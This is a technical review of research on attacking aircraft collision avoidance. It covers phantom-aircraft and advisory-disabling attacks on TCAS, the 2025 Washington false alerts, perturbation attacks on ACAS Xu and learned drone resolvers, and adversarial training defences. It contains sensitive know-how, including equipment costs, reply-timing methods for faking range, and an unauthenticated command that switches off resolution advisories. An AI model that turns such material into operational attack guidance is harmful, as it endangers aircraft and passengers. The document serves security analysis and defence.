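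In *On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities*, Berges, Shivakumar and colleagues (2020) planned an attack on two aircraft that approach each other head-on at safely different altitudes. The attacker would block the first aircraft's signals so that the second loses track of it, then use a phantom aircraft to trigger an advisory that sends the second through the first's altitude.

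The experiment tested only parts of this plan. Berges and colleagues had no TCAS unit, so they wrote two simplified software models of an aircraft that tracked each other at zero speed. Each test lasted ten minutes, or about 600 rounds of questions and replies. They also sent the signals through two real radios, which together cost about $3,300, but even the best run lost nearly 60% of the messages, and they did the remaining tests in software.

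Berges and colleagues' program could produce valid messages, but its timing was too imprecise to fake a range. A microsecond of error in the reply time changes the apparent range by 150 metres. They report no success rate or maximum distance for the attack, and the experiment doesn't show that it would work on an aircraft.

### How often would a phantom change the flight path?

Smith and colleagues assumed that the attacker can transmit convincing replies and simulated what the aircraft would do. They tested ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, using the official code from the standard for airliners. That code looks up its decisions in tables, with no neural network, and it differs from the ACAS Xu version.

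The simulated aircraft followed 6,000 recorded flight paths near six airports. The attacker sat on the ground under the middle or end of each path and replied to every interrogation without changing the timing. The phantom aircraft therefore always appeared at the attacker's real distance and bearing, and the attacker could choose only the phantom's altitude.

This works best against low aircraft, which spend longer near the attacker. From the surveillance rules, Smith and colleagues calculated that the attacker should be within about 3.1 nautical miles of the aircraft in the least favourable case, and that aircraft between 2,350 and 13,306 ft are the most exposed. The simulation agreed. The table gives the share of flights with a resolution advisory for at least one second:

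| Flight phase | All flights | Flights that start and end in the exposed band |
|---|---|---|
| Descending | 67.8% of 2,763 | 85.9% of 1,571 |
| Level | 20.1% of 2,103 | 60.3% of 658 |
| Climbing | 30.4% of 1,134 | 84.6% of 227 |
| Total | 44.0% of 6,000 | 78.9% of 2,456 |

The overall success rate of 44% depends heavily on which flights are in the sample. Among the 2,779 flights that neither started nor ended in the band, the attack succeeded on only 178, or 6.4%. Success rates by airport ranged from 18.7% at Washington Dulles to 63.0% at London Heathrow.

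Both figures in the bottom row are also for the best attack the researchers found for each flight. They knew the whole flight path in advance and searched over the phantom's climb rate, the moment it crosses the aircraft's altitude and the attacker's position, with up to 20 rounds per flight. A real attacker would have to commit to one plan before knowing exactly how the aircraft will fly. But an attacker who could also fake the range would have more options than the simulated one.

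Successful attacks moved the aircraft an average of 590 ft from its original altitude. This is enough to disrupt a busy approach, where aircraft waiting to land often circle in layers 1,000 ft apart. But an aircraft moved 590 ft towards the next layer would still be about 410 ft from the aircraft there, well above the 100 ft that counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The simulation measured how often an attacker can displace an aircraft. It included no real aircraft nearby, so it did not measure how often this would cause a collision.

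The attacker would need a specialised amplifier, an antenna that follows the aircraft, and up to 500 watts of transmitting power. Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone could buy these parts off the shelf, because they operate on restricted frequencies.

### A phantom on certified equipment

*On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack on a real TCAS. The researchers connected certified Garmin avionics to a simulator that supplied flight data such as altitude and speed, without flying an aircraft. They enclosed the antennas in a shielded box to keep the signals from escaping. They assumed a professional attacker at a fixed location with about $10,000 of commercially available equipment.

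Range had defeated earlier attempts. To make a phantom appear closer than the transmitter really is, the attacker has to reply sooner than the 128 microseconds in the standard. Longo and colleagues' equipment managed this reliably with a delay of 100 microseconds, but at 80 microseconds only about 45% of the replies were on time. The 28 microseconds they gained correspond to

28 µs × 300 m/µs ÷ 2 = 4.2 km

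A transmitter up to 4.2 km away can create a phantom aircraft at distance zero. If the attacker's equipment needed no processing time, the limit would be about 19 km.

In 25 test runs, the researchers made a phantom aircraft appear to approach from 12 nautical miles away at 100 knots. The distance on the cockpit display differed from the intended distance by a median of about 125 metres. The phantom triggered a traffic advisory at about 1,500 metres and a resolution advisory at about 800 metres. In another test, repeated 200 times, they placed a stationary phantom just close enough to trigger a resolution advisory. The advisory took at most 20 seconds to appear.

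Longo and colleagues estimate from these times that an attacker has about an 80% chance of causing a resolution advisory in flight. About 80% of the advisories in the test appeared within 16 seconds, in which time an airliner cruising at 950 km/h covers 4.2 km.

The estimate combines conditions that don't occur together. An airliner at cruising speed usually flies at 10 km or higher, which keeps it more than 4.2 km from any transmitter on the ground. At lower altitudes it flies more slowly, and at 250 knots it takes 33 seconds to cover 4.2 km, longer than any advisory took in the test. On timing alone, an attack on a low aircraft should therefore succeed more than 80% of the time. But the shielded box contained no other radio traffic, and Longo and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would have to filter out other aircraft's signals, transmit with enough power and track the target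 precisely. Nobody has measured how much these difficulties lower the success rate.

The attacker could set the phantom's altitude, speed and range, but not its bearing, because the phantom always appears in the direction of the transmitter. This limit hardly matters for TCAS, which issues only vertical instructions. The ACAS Xu networks issue turns, so an attacker at a fixed location could provoke a turn but would have much less control over its direction.

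Longo and colleagues also found a simpler attack that doesn't involve fake aircraft. Ground stations can instruct TCAS to issue only traffic advisories, and TCAS doesn't check who sent the instruction. A false instruction switched off resolution advisories every time. The crew would still be warned about a real intruder, but not told how to avoid it. This attack doesn't change the observed positions, so it has no direct counterpart in the experiments on neural networks. The draft standards for ACAS X happen to remove this weakness, because ACAS X doesn't use the setting in its calculations.

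### CISA's judgement and the false alerts in Washington

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published both weaknesses on 21 January 2025 in its advisory *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. The advisory rates the phantom aircraft attack 6.0 and the disabling attack 7.1 on a severity scale from 0 to 10. Airlines can prevent the disabling attack by installing a newer transponder or ACAS X, but there is no fix for the phantom aircraft attack.

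CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting either weakness and judged that they are "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting" because they require very specific conditions. It describes both as highly complex to exploit, but in its detailed scores it rates the complexity of the disabling attack as low. Longo and colleagues also consider that attack feasible for someone with limited expertise. CISA's judgement is therefore more convincing for phantom aircraft than for disabled advisories.

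Less than six weeks later, on 1 March 2025, false alerts disrupted landings at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport for three hours. In *Unknown Target*, Longo and colleagues reconstruct the events from public recordings and broadcasts. Of the ten aircraft that received alerts, eight received instructions to descend and three broke off their approach. One pilot said the aircraft was at about 1,200 ft at the time. Neither the crews nor the controllers could find another aircraft, but in 106 of the 110 messages the aircraft broadcast about the encounters, the reported intruder was at the same altitude.

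Longo and colleagues conclude that an attack on TCAS in flight has probably already happened. They believe a transmitter on the ground imitated an older type of transponder, which is easier to copy than the modern type in their 2024 experiment. In the laboratory, they used this method to make a phantom aircraft appear 1.9 km closer than its transmitter. From the recorded alerts, they calculate a 94% probability that the source was inside the restricted zone around the US Naval Observatory, where the vice president lives.

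US officials have attributed the alerts to government equipment rather than an attack. US Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson (2025) wrote that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had activated nearby. The acting head of the FAA confirmed at a Senate hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing such equipment on the TCAS frequency band, FlightGlobal reported. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

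The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Random noise doesn't easily explain a constant altitude, so something probably transmitted well-formed replies, and a location inside the restricted zone fits government equipment at least as well as an intruder. Nobody can tell from the recordings whether anyone meant to create a phantom. If the FAA is right, the incident wasn't a malicious attack and doesn't contradict CISA's forecast about attackers. It still shows that a transmitter outside a laboratory can trigger resolution advisories on several airliners in one morning.

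### What the FAA can detect

*Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), assessed how well the FAA protects eight aviation systems that depend on radio signals. GAO found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not completed the risk and mitigation assessments needed to address them. The FAA also had no defined way to monitor and detect all such threats in real time. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations on the FAA's behalf.

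GAO's examples of false messages concern the text links between controllers, airlines and crews. An attacker could, for instance, send a crew a false cancellation of its clearance, which could delay or endanger the flight. But a resolver doesn't take text messages as input, so these examples aren't evidence that an attacker could alter the positions and velocities the resolver observes.

Satellite navigation is more relevant, because it supplies the ownship's position and the positions in ADS-B broadcasts. GAO's follow-up post, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, describes a 2022 incident near Dallas, attributed to spoofing, that delayed more than 230 departures and forced pilots to switch to ground-based navigation and radar guidance. The same year, jamming at Denver reduced the accuracy of aircraft navigation and affected onboard safety systems. GAO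 also reports that such interference is increasing in the Baltic region, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

These incidents show that attackers can corrupt the source of a resolver's position data across a wide area, but not that anyone has shifted a chosen aircraft's reported position by a chosen small amount. Such an attack would be harder for the FAA to find. FAA officials told GAO that they lack tools to detect some kinds of interference as it happens, mainly because of budget constraints, so the agency investigates incidents only after someone reports them. The trouble at Dallas was obvious to pilots and controllers, but a crew might not notice a shift of a few hundred feet in another aircraft's reported position.

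## Are small crafted perturbations a realistic threat in aviation?

Small errors in a real aircraft's position are harder to deliver than a phantom aircraft, but researchers who study them argue that an attacker would want them because they are hard to notice. Wang and colleagues describe such an attack as making the smallest change that works, at as few steps as possible, to avoid detection. They show that the attack needs few false observations, but they didn't test whether a detector would catch them.

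Studying worst-case errors can also be useful when no attacker exists, because a resolver that is safe for every error within a budget is also safe for every natural error within it. Wang and colleagues add that harmful inputs occur without an attacker, and give the example of a few stickers on the ground that could send a self-driving car into the opposite lane. Their source is a security laboratory's study of Tesla's Autopilot, so the example is actually an attack. The argument holds without the example, but a resolver that fails under the worst error in the budget may never encounter that error by chance.

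### What a budget of 0.03 means in feet and degrees

Wang and colleagues used a budget of 0.03 for their timed attacks. The table shows how large that can be for the ACAS Xu inputs, assuming that each input's range is rescaled to length 1. *Reluplex* gives the inputs' units, and both *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) and *SpecRepair* (2021) confirm the ranges.

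| Input | Span | Error at ε = 0.005 | Error at ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 60,760 ft | 304 ft | 1,823 ft |
| Angle to intruder | 360° | 1.8° | 10.8° |
| Relative heading of intruder | 360° | 1.8° | 10.8° |
| Speed of ownship | 1,100 ft/s | 5.5 ft/s | 33 ft/s |
| Speed of intruder | 1,200 ft/s | 6 ft/s | 36 ft/s |

An error of 1,823 ft is more than three times the NMAC distance of 500 ft. If two aircraft approach each other at a combined 385 ft/s, it throws off the estimated time until they meet by almost five seconds. That error is not small for a collision avoidance system, but it is only 6% of the minimum separation for a resolver that keeps airliners 5 nautical miles apart.

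The sideways position error caused by an angle error grows with distance. An angle error of 10.8 degrees shifts an intruder's apparent position by about 570 ft at a distance of 3,000 ft, and by about 5,800 ft at 5 nautical miles.

Section 91.227 of the US aviation regulations requires ADS-B position accuracy of better than 0.05 nautical miles (304 ft), which corresponds to ε = 0.005 for the distance input. A budget of 0.03 is six times as large, so it covers ordinary position errors but also many errors that working equipment should almost never produce. The bearings TCAS measures are far less accurate than ADS-B positions.

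If the perturbation budgets in *Reluplex*'s robustness test applied to rescaled inputs, normal-sized ADS-B errors would not have changed the advisory at any of the five points it tested.

Wang and colleagues don't give a physical scale for their simulator, so readers can't convert their 0.03 into feet from the paper alone. If they rescaled positions to run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.03 stays below 500 ft only if the airspace is less than 16,667 ft (5.1 km) wide. They adapted their simulator from earlier work by Yang and Wei, whose later air taxi simulator, described in *Scalable Multi-Agent Computational Guidance with Separation Assurance for Autonomous Urban Air Mobility*, places neighbouring landing sites 16 km apart. In an airspace of that width, 0.03 would be 480 metres (1,575 ft), or half as much if positions ran from −1 to 1. The two simulators are different, so this is only an illustration,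 but it suggests that Wang and colleagues' attack could involve errors larger than the 500 ft NMAC distance.

### Would the false values agree with one another?

Attacks such as FGSM treat the inputs as independent, but many of them describe the same motion. For instance, Wang and colleagues' resolver observes its own velocity in the x and y directions and its own speed. Suppose the two velocities are 0.30 and 0.40 and the speed is 0.50, all on a common scale. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.03 might raise both velocities and lower the speed. The velocities then imply a speed of 0.54, while the speed input is 0.47. A program could detect this contradiction with a single calculation.

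The ACAS Xu inputs don't contradict each other within a single observation, but they can do so from one second to the next. With ρ, θ, ψ and the speeds as defined earlier, the distance to the intruder should change at the rate

dρ/dt = v_int·cos(ψ − θ) − v_own·cos θ

In a head-on encounter, θ is 0 and ψ is 180 degrees, so the distance shrinks at a rate equal to the sum of the two speeds. An attacker who falsifies the distance has to keep the false values consistent with this formula.

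FGSM does not use the formula, so it may make the distance 1,823 ft too long one second and 1,823 ft too short the next. If two aircraft were closing at 385 ft/s, the intruder would then seem to approach by 4,031 ft in one second, but the ACAS Xu inputs can only represent closing speeds up to 2,400 ft/s.

The attacker can avoid such a jump by also making the intruder's speed slightly wrong, so that the distance error builds up gradually. With a speed error of 36 ft/s, the distance error takes about 51 seconds to reach 1,823 ft. After 20 seconds it is only 720 ft, which corresponds to a budget of 0.012. Staying consistent therefore limits what an attacker can do in a short encounter, but limits it less if the attack starts a minute earlier, while the aircraft are still far apart.

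A phantom aircraft is easier to keep plausible than a small perturbation, because it needs only a believable path and doesn't have to match the motion of a real aircraft. An attacker worried about consistency checks may therefore prefer a phantom, even though it is the larger deception.

### What would a tracking filter remove?

A tracking filter combines each measurement with a prediction based on earlier ones. In its simplest form, it calculates

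estimate = prediction + K·(measurement − prediction)

where K is a number between 0 and 1. A small K means that the filter trusts its prediction more than the new measurement. The table shows what happens to a false distance if K is 0.3 (an invented value) and the prediction is otherwise perfect.

| False measurement | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1,823 ft too far, for one second only | 547 ft |
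| Alternately 1,823 ft too far and too near | settles at 322 ft |
| 1,823 ft too far, for five seconds | 1,517 ft |
| 1,823 ft too far, for ten seconds | 1,772 ft |

The filter removes most of a brief or alternating error but very little of a steady one. Real filters also estimate velocity, and many discard measurements that lie too far from the prediction. Discarding those measurements would stop a sudden shift but not a gradual one.

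In their timed attack, Wang and colleagues fed each false observation directly to the networks. A filter in between would remove most of the effect of isolated false observations. The attack would do better if its false observations came in unbroken runs, which is possible because danger tends to last for several steps, but Wang and colleagues don't report how they were spaced. An attacker who knows the filter could also calculate which error does the most harm after filtering.

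### Could an attacker compute the errors during an encounter?

Whether an attacker could compute a perturbation during an encounter depends on the method. Kashyap and colleagues' solver took minutes to hours to find a smallest change, which is too slow for an encounter that lasts about a minute. FGSM is fast enough, because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. For an ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 units, each pass takes about 13,000 multiplications, and an ordinary laptop can do both in well under a millisecond.

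It is harder to know what the aircraft is observing at that moment. The attacker has to measure the positions of both aircraft, calculate the perturbation and transmit it before the next update. If the measurements are one second old and the aircraft are closing at 385 ft/s, the attacker's distance is wrong by 385 ft, or 0.006 on the rescaled input. This error is a fifth of a perturbation budget of 0.03, and the attacker can remove most of it by extrapolating the motion. FGSM also needs only the signs of the gradient, which often stay the same over such a short distance. Speed of calculation is therefore a weak objection to FGSM, but getting the false values into the aircraft remains much harder than computing them.

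### How likely are the same errors by chance?

Worst-case analysis treats every error within the budget as equally important. *Adaptive stress testing* instead looks for the most probable way a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to ACAS X prototypes obtained from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They argue that searching for any failure, however improbable, isn't very informative, because a sufficiently unlucky chain of events can defeat almost any system.

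The method needs a simulator and a probability model for the disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise and the movements of other aircraft. A search algorithm takes over the choice of disturbances from the random number generator and works as follows:

1. It chooses a disturbance at each time step and lets the simulator calculate what the aircraft do.
2. At the end of the encounter, it receives a score that favours an NMAC and favours probable disturbances.
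3. It repeats this many times and tries variations of the most promising sequences more often.

If p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability density of disturbance xₜ in state sₜ, the search looks for the sequence that ends in an NMAC and has the largest value of

log p(x₀ | s₀) + log p(x₁ | s₁) + … + log p(x_T | s_T)

The algorithm can test the avoidance system without access to its internals. One version controls only the seeds of the random number generator, so it can also test a simulator whose internal state is hidden.

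Suppose a sensor's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and independent from one second to the next. The table compares three sequences of errors that might each cause an NMAC. Each likelihood is relative to a flight with no errors.

| Errors | Relative likelihood | Allowed by a budget of 3σ? |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ in each of ten seconds | 0.0067 | yes |
| 5σ in one second | 0.0000037 | no |
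| 3σ in each of ten seconds | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | yes |

Stress testing would report the ten small errors first. A worst-case analysis with a budget of 3σ would treat the ten small errors and the ten large ones the same, and would exclude the single 5σ error. A worst-case attack can therefore find a failure that would practically never occur naturally, while its budget excludes a more probable one.

These likelihoods depend heavily on the noise model. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time, but errors in satellite positions often drift slowly. If a single 3σ error persists for ten seconds, its relative likelihood is about 0.01 instead of 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The claim that worst-case testing also covers natural errors is therefore strongest for slow, persistent errors. No noise model applies to an attacker, who can cause an improbable sequence deliberately.

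The same idea can be applied to single decisions. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calculates bounds on the probability of each advisory when the observation varies at random. It covers 25 randomly chosen inputs to one ACAS Xu network and lets the distance and angle to the intruder vary by up to 5% of their spans (3,038 ft and 18 degrees). Each calculation took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. If such a calculation showed that a wrong advisory had a one-in-a-million probability, the network could be acceptable for natural errors and still fail the robustness test in *Reluplex*, which checks only whether a harmful error exists.

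*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) extended stress testing to many learned resolvers at once. The simulated sector has two crossing routes, and every aircraft can only speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Updates arrive every 12 seconds, the longest interval for en-route radar. In one method, some aircraft follow a learned resolver while others follow a second network designed to cause conflicts. Another method searches for unfavourable environment settings, and a third combines the two. Guo and colleagues report that the framework found varied failures.

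The attack in the study is closer to hostile flying than to false observations, because every aircraft receives the true state of all the others. The study also departs from the original aim of stress testing, because the hostile network's reward doesn't depend on how probable its behaviour is. The network earns the full reward for coming within 3 nautical miles of another aircraft and part of it for coming within 10.

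As a result, some of the failures may be weak evidence of flaws in the resolver. Suppose one hostile aircraft flies ahead of a protected one at the minimum speed of 156 knots, and another follows at the maximum of 346 knots. If they start 20 nautical miles apart, the gap shrinks to 6 nautical miles in about four and a half minutes. After that, no resolver limited to speed changes, learned or not, can keep the protected aircraft 3 nautical miles from both.

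### What does the neural network add to the risk?

TCAS contains no neural network, and it still responded to a phantom in the laboratory. The ACAS Xu tables would have the same problem. In 2025, Roux, Perotto and Picard, in *Towards Scalable Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspaces with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, described how the official ACAS Xu specification handles several intruders. It looks up the cost of each advisory for each intruder, adds the costs and chooses the advisory with the lowest total. A phantom's costs enter the sum like any others, as this example with invented numbers shows:

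| | Cost of turning left | Cost of turning right |
|---|---|---|
| Real intruder on the left | 10 | 2 |
| Phantom on the right | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 11 | 14 |

Without the phantom, the aircraft turns right, away from the real intruder. With the phantom, it turns left, towards it.

Small errors can also change the advice a table gives. The table for Julian and Kochenderfer's turning system has 41 values for the angle to the intruder. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so an error of 10.8 degrees always shifts the angle to a different entry. A table has no gradient for FGSM to follow, but an attacker with a copy of it can check every combination of entries within reach. Even if the perturbation can shift each of five inputs by up to two entries in either direction, there are only 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations.

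The network does add approximation error. Julian and Kochenderfer's climb and descent networks give the same advisory as their table in 94.9% of states. Many of the differences are probably harmless, but they give an attacker more places to look for a bad decision. Testing the table also can't reveal a weakness that exists only in the network.

Resolvers trained by reinforcement learning have no underlying table to compare with. A fair comparison would be a conventional planner such as Yang and Wei's, which has no trained network. Before each decision, it runs up to 100 simulations of the next three steps, with random variation in how the aircraft move. This makes it tolerant of uncertain motion, but if an aircraft's position is false, every simulation starts from that false position, so averaging them doesn't remove the error.

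The experiments don't show how much more vulnerable a learned resolver is than a non-learned one. Wang and colleagues compared learned agents only with one another, and Kashyap and colleagues attacked only neural networks. The closest to a direct comparison is Lee and colleagues' *differential stress testing*, which runs two systems side by side and searches for the most probable encounter in which one fails and the other doesn't. But they used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, and neither was a neural network.

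The same design would work for attacks. A researcher could give the ACAS Xu networks and tables identical false observations, follow both encounters to the end, and count the NMACs that occur only with the network and those that occur only with the table. The attacker should also optimise the errors against each system separately, because errors computed from the network's gradient would make the table look safer than it is.

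### Which systems are in service?

Most commercial and general aviation aircraft still use TCAS II, according to Roux and colleagues, and its successor, ACAS X, relies on tables. In 2017, Gopinath and colleagues wrote that the FAA was exploring a version of ACAS Xu with 45 neural networks. Two years later, Julian and Kochenderfer described networks only as a suggested way to compress the tables. The official specification that Roux and colleagues cite uses the costs from the tables, so the attacks on the ACAS Xu networks target research prototypes.

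ACAS Xu has flown in demonstrations on NASA's Ikhana, an uncrewed aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer describe it as issuing turn advisories to remote pilots, so a person decides whether to follow them. That person may not be much protection against a bad advisory, because collision avoidance leaves little time to question it.

Resolvers trained by reinforcement learning are further from use. Wang and colleagues call theirs a proof of concept, Guo and colleagues tested theirs in simulation, and Roux and colleagues still list safety, robustness and scalability as open problems. None of these papers describes a learned resolver in service, even with a human approving its decisions.

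The case for introducing learned avoidance comes from dense traffic. Roux and colleagues placed two to eight aircraft around a circle 45 km across, pointed them all at the centre and ran 50,000 simulations for each number of aircraft. With two aircraft, the table never allowed a near mid-air collision. With more than three, the official method of adding up costs did worse than random turns. Ordinary traffic rarely converges on a single point, so the result applies more to crowded drone airspace, where Roux and colleagues want to use learned avoidance, than to today's airliners.

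## How much safety does adversarial training recover?

Adversarial training feeds a resolver false observations during training so that it learns to fly safely despite them. The simulator has the true positions, so the reward can be based on what actually happens in the airspace rather than on what the resolver observes.

### The minimax objective

Researchers often describe this problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* summarises the model, in which each step runs as follows:

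1. The airspace is in a true state s.
2. An adversary ν shows the resolver a false observation ν(s), which must come from a permitted set B(s) around s.
3. The resolver picks manoeuvre a with probability π(a | ν(s)).
4. The aircraft move to the next state s' with probability p(s' | s, a).
5. The resolver receives a reward r.

The false observation enters only in step 3, so the laws of motion stay the same under attack. Training then looks for the resolver settings θ that solve

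max over θ of [ min over ν of E( r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ) ]

This is the same minimax criterion as in Pieper's training in AAM-Gym, which favours the resolver that does best against its own worst adversary.

Solving this exactly is impractical because every change to θ requires a new search for the worst adversary. Researchers therefore use methods that need less computation. They can compute false observations from a gradient and mix them into the training flights, or penalise the resolver whenever its choice for a false observation differs from its choice for the true one.

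### One training loop, step by step

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) combines both substitutes. Its delivery drones fly in BlueSky, an air traffic simulator, on two routes about 10 km long that cross and later merge. Each drone cruises at about 20 m/s, and once a second it can speed up or slow down by 2.57 m/s or hold its speed. Its 36 inputs are six numbers for itself and six for each of up to five drones within 500 metres. All positions come from GPS, through either the drone's own receiver or the other drones' broadcasts. An NMAC here means that two drones are less than 100 metres apart.

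The network has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each speed change, and the critic estimates the value V of the situation, meaning the total future reward. Training goes like this:

1. Train an ordinary resolver on true observations, then freeze a copy of it, called the teacher.
2. Start training a second resolver, and pick the probability R that an observation will be false.
3. Let all the drones fly with the current version of the second resolver.
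4. After each step, calculate the reward from the true positions.
5. Compute the gradient of the teacher's value at the true state, and use it to build a false observation.
6. Show the drone the false observation with probability R, and the true one otherwise.
7. After a batch of flights, make the speed changes that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less probable. The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), removes the incentive to change any probability by more than 20% in one update.
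8. In the same update, apply two penalties. One grows when the resolver's probabilities differ between the true and the false observation, and the other when its probabilities for true observations drift away from the teacher's.
9. Return to step 2 with a new R. The values range from 0 to 0.5.

The formula for the false observation in step 5 is

x' = x − κ·sign(∇V(x))

Here x is the true observation, and κ lists the largest error allowed for each input, for example 60 metres for each position coordinate, 2 m/s for speed and 5 degrees for heading. This is FGSM applied to the critic's value, with a separate limit, in physical units, for each input.

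Zongo and colleagues prove that the value at x' exceeds the lowest value within the limits by at most (L/2)·‖κ‖², where ‖κ‖ is the ordinary length of the list κ and L bounds how fast the gradient can change. They acknowledge that their network has kinks where no finite L exists and only a weaker guarantee holds. The position errors are also large for a method that relies on the slope at one point. If two drones' errors point in opposite directions, the distance between them can be wrong by 170 metres, more than the 100 metres that defines an NMAC.

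### Does the formula find the most harmful error?

The formula minimises V(x'), the value the situation would have if the false observation were true. The minimax objective instead requires the value of the true situation after the resolver has acted on the false observation.

For example, suppose a resolver slows down whenever another drone ahead appears to be within 150 metres, and the real distance is 120 metres. A false distance of 60 metres has a very low value because the situation looks dangerous, but the resolver still slows down, as it should. A false distance of 180 metres has a higher value but does more harm, because the resolver does not slow down.

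The formula's errors can still cause NMACs, perhaps because they sometimes make a drone that is ahead seem to be behind. A resolver that handles false alarms may not handle errors that hide a real danger. A stronger version of the training would compute the gradient of the value after the manoeuvre, which Zongo and colleagues use in their performance bound.

### What does "35% corruption" mean?

Zongo and colleagues flew the ordinary and the adversarially trained resolver in 100 simulated episodes and varied R from 0 to 1:

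| Share of false observations (R) | NMACs per episode, ordinary resolver | NMACs per episode, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about the same as the trained one | near zero |
| 0.25 | near zero | near zero |
| 0.35 | rising steeply | near zero |
| 0.95 | about 18 | about 5 |

Adversarial training did not visibly worsen performance on true observations. Under the heaviest attack in the table, it prevented roughly 70% of the NMACs. The near-zero rate at 35% is less impressive than it sounds because the ordinary resolver also stayed near zero up to about 25%. The paper doesn't give the number of flights per episode, so the counts can't be converted into a risk per flight.

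R is how often an observation is false, and κ separately sets the size of the error. At R = 0.35, about two observations in three are exactly right, and in the rest the formula pushes every input that affects the value to its limit. At R = 0.1, false observations are rarer, but the errors are just as large. The experiment varied only R, so it doesn't show what would happen with position errors of 100 metres.

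Each second's observation in the simulator is also false with probability R, independently of the others. At R = 0.35, a run of false observations lasts 1.5 seconds on average, during which a drone at cruising speed covers about 31 metres. The next true observation usually arrives in time for a correction. A spoofer who has captured a drone's GPS receiver would falsify every position until the receiver recovers, which is closer to R = 1. Zongo and colleagues cite field trials in which 5–40% of spoofing attacks succeeded, but those percentages are shares of attacks, not of observations, so they don't make R = 0.35 realistic for a drone under attack.

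The authors acknowledge this limitation. Their model doesn't cover what they call a drag-off attack, in which the spoofer first matches the genuine signal and then slowly pulls the reported position away, so that the motion remains plausible. They expect the advantage of their training to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

### What does the performance bound guarantee?

The first penalty in step 8 is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

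D = Σ π(a | x)·log[ π(a | x) / π(a | x') ]

It is zero if the resolver treats the true observation x and the false observation x' alike. If its average is at most B, Zongo and colleagues show that false observations reduce the expected total reward by at most

[ γR / (1 − γ) ]·Q_max·√(2B)

where Q_max is the largest possible size of a Q-value. The bound grows in proportion to R, so the guaranteed loss doubles when false observations become twice as frequent.

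With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the fraction in front equals 99R, or about 35 at R = 0.35. All rewards in this simulator are zero or negative, so the total can never fall by more than Q_max anyway. The bound therefore adds information only if √(2B) is below 1/35, which means B must be below about 0.0004. At that level, a false observation can shift only about 1.4 percentage points of probability, on average, from one speed change to another. The paper doesn't report the B that the resolver achieved. The bound also applies to total reward, so it doesn't directly limit the number of NMACs.

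The two penalties work only in combination. With the first alone, the resolver had many NMACs even on true observations. The resolver can satisfy that penalty by reacting less to all observations, and nothing in the training preserved its earlier skill. With the second alone, it flew well at low R, but its performance dropped sharply when R exceeded about 0.5.

### Training against corrupted manoeuvres

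Panda and Guo's defences for drones begin with an adversary that interferes with the manoeuvre instead of the observation. They used this action-robust training against spoofing in 2024, and both of their 2025 methods build on it. The resolver is trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method for continuous outputs. During training the drone executes a mixture:

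a = (1 − α)·a_agent + α·a_adversary

The agent learns to raise the total reward and the adversary learns to lower it. The share α sets the adversary's influence.

This prepares the resolver for a manoeuvre that goes slightly wrong, whatever the reason, but a false observation can cause a larger error. Suppose the right setting for one of the outputs is 0.8 and the adversary chooses 0. With α = 0.1, the drone executes 0.72. A false observation might make the network output 0.1, a much larger change than the adversary could cause in training.

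Later tests suggest that action-robust training isn't enough by itself. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* starts from an action-robust policy with α = 0.1. With a constant position error of 0.05 units and eight moving obstacles, that policy averaged more conflicts than any of the three versions that were trained further, and its results varied the most.

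### How large are budgets of 2.0 and 2.5?

Wang and colleagues attacked with a budget of 0.03, while Panda and Guo use budgets of 2.0 and 2.5, but the units differ. In the attack that Panda and Guo describe in most detail, the attacker subtracts each input's mean, divides by its standard deviation, adds an error of up to the budget ε and converts the result back, so a budget of 2.0 allows an error of up to two standard deviations. They don't restate the scaling for the PGD attack in their main test, but it is probably the same.

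Such errors are large compared with the drone's protection radius of 1.5 simulator units. The drone flies from around (0, 2, 5) to (10, 10, 5.5) in the same units. If its distance to the goal in the first coordinate falls steadily from 10 to 0, the standard deviation of that input is about 2.9 units. A budget of 2.0 then allows an error of 5.8 units, and 2.5 allows 7.2. Even if the budgets were in raw units, they would exceed the protection radius. These experiments test severe corruption of the observation, so they provide little evidence about small perturbations that a crew or a monitoring program might overlook.

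### Switching among policies, and the price of caution

Panda and Guo found that no single action-robust policy coped best with attacks of every strength. They therefore trained four, with α from 0.1 to 0.4, and added the ordinary DDPG policy. A selection program learns which of the five to use:

1. Attack the observations with a given budget.
2. For each policy, measure how far the attack shifts the distribution of its critic's values.
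3. Give the policies with smaller shifts a higher probability of earning a reward of 1 instead of 0.
4. Choose policies by Thompson sampling, which keeps an estimate of each policy's chance of success, draws a random value from each estimate and picks the policy with the highest draw.
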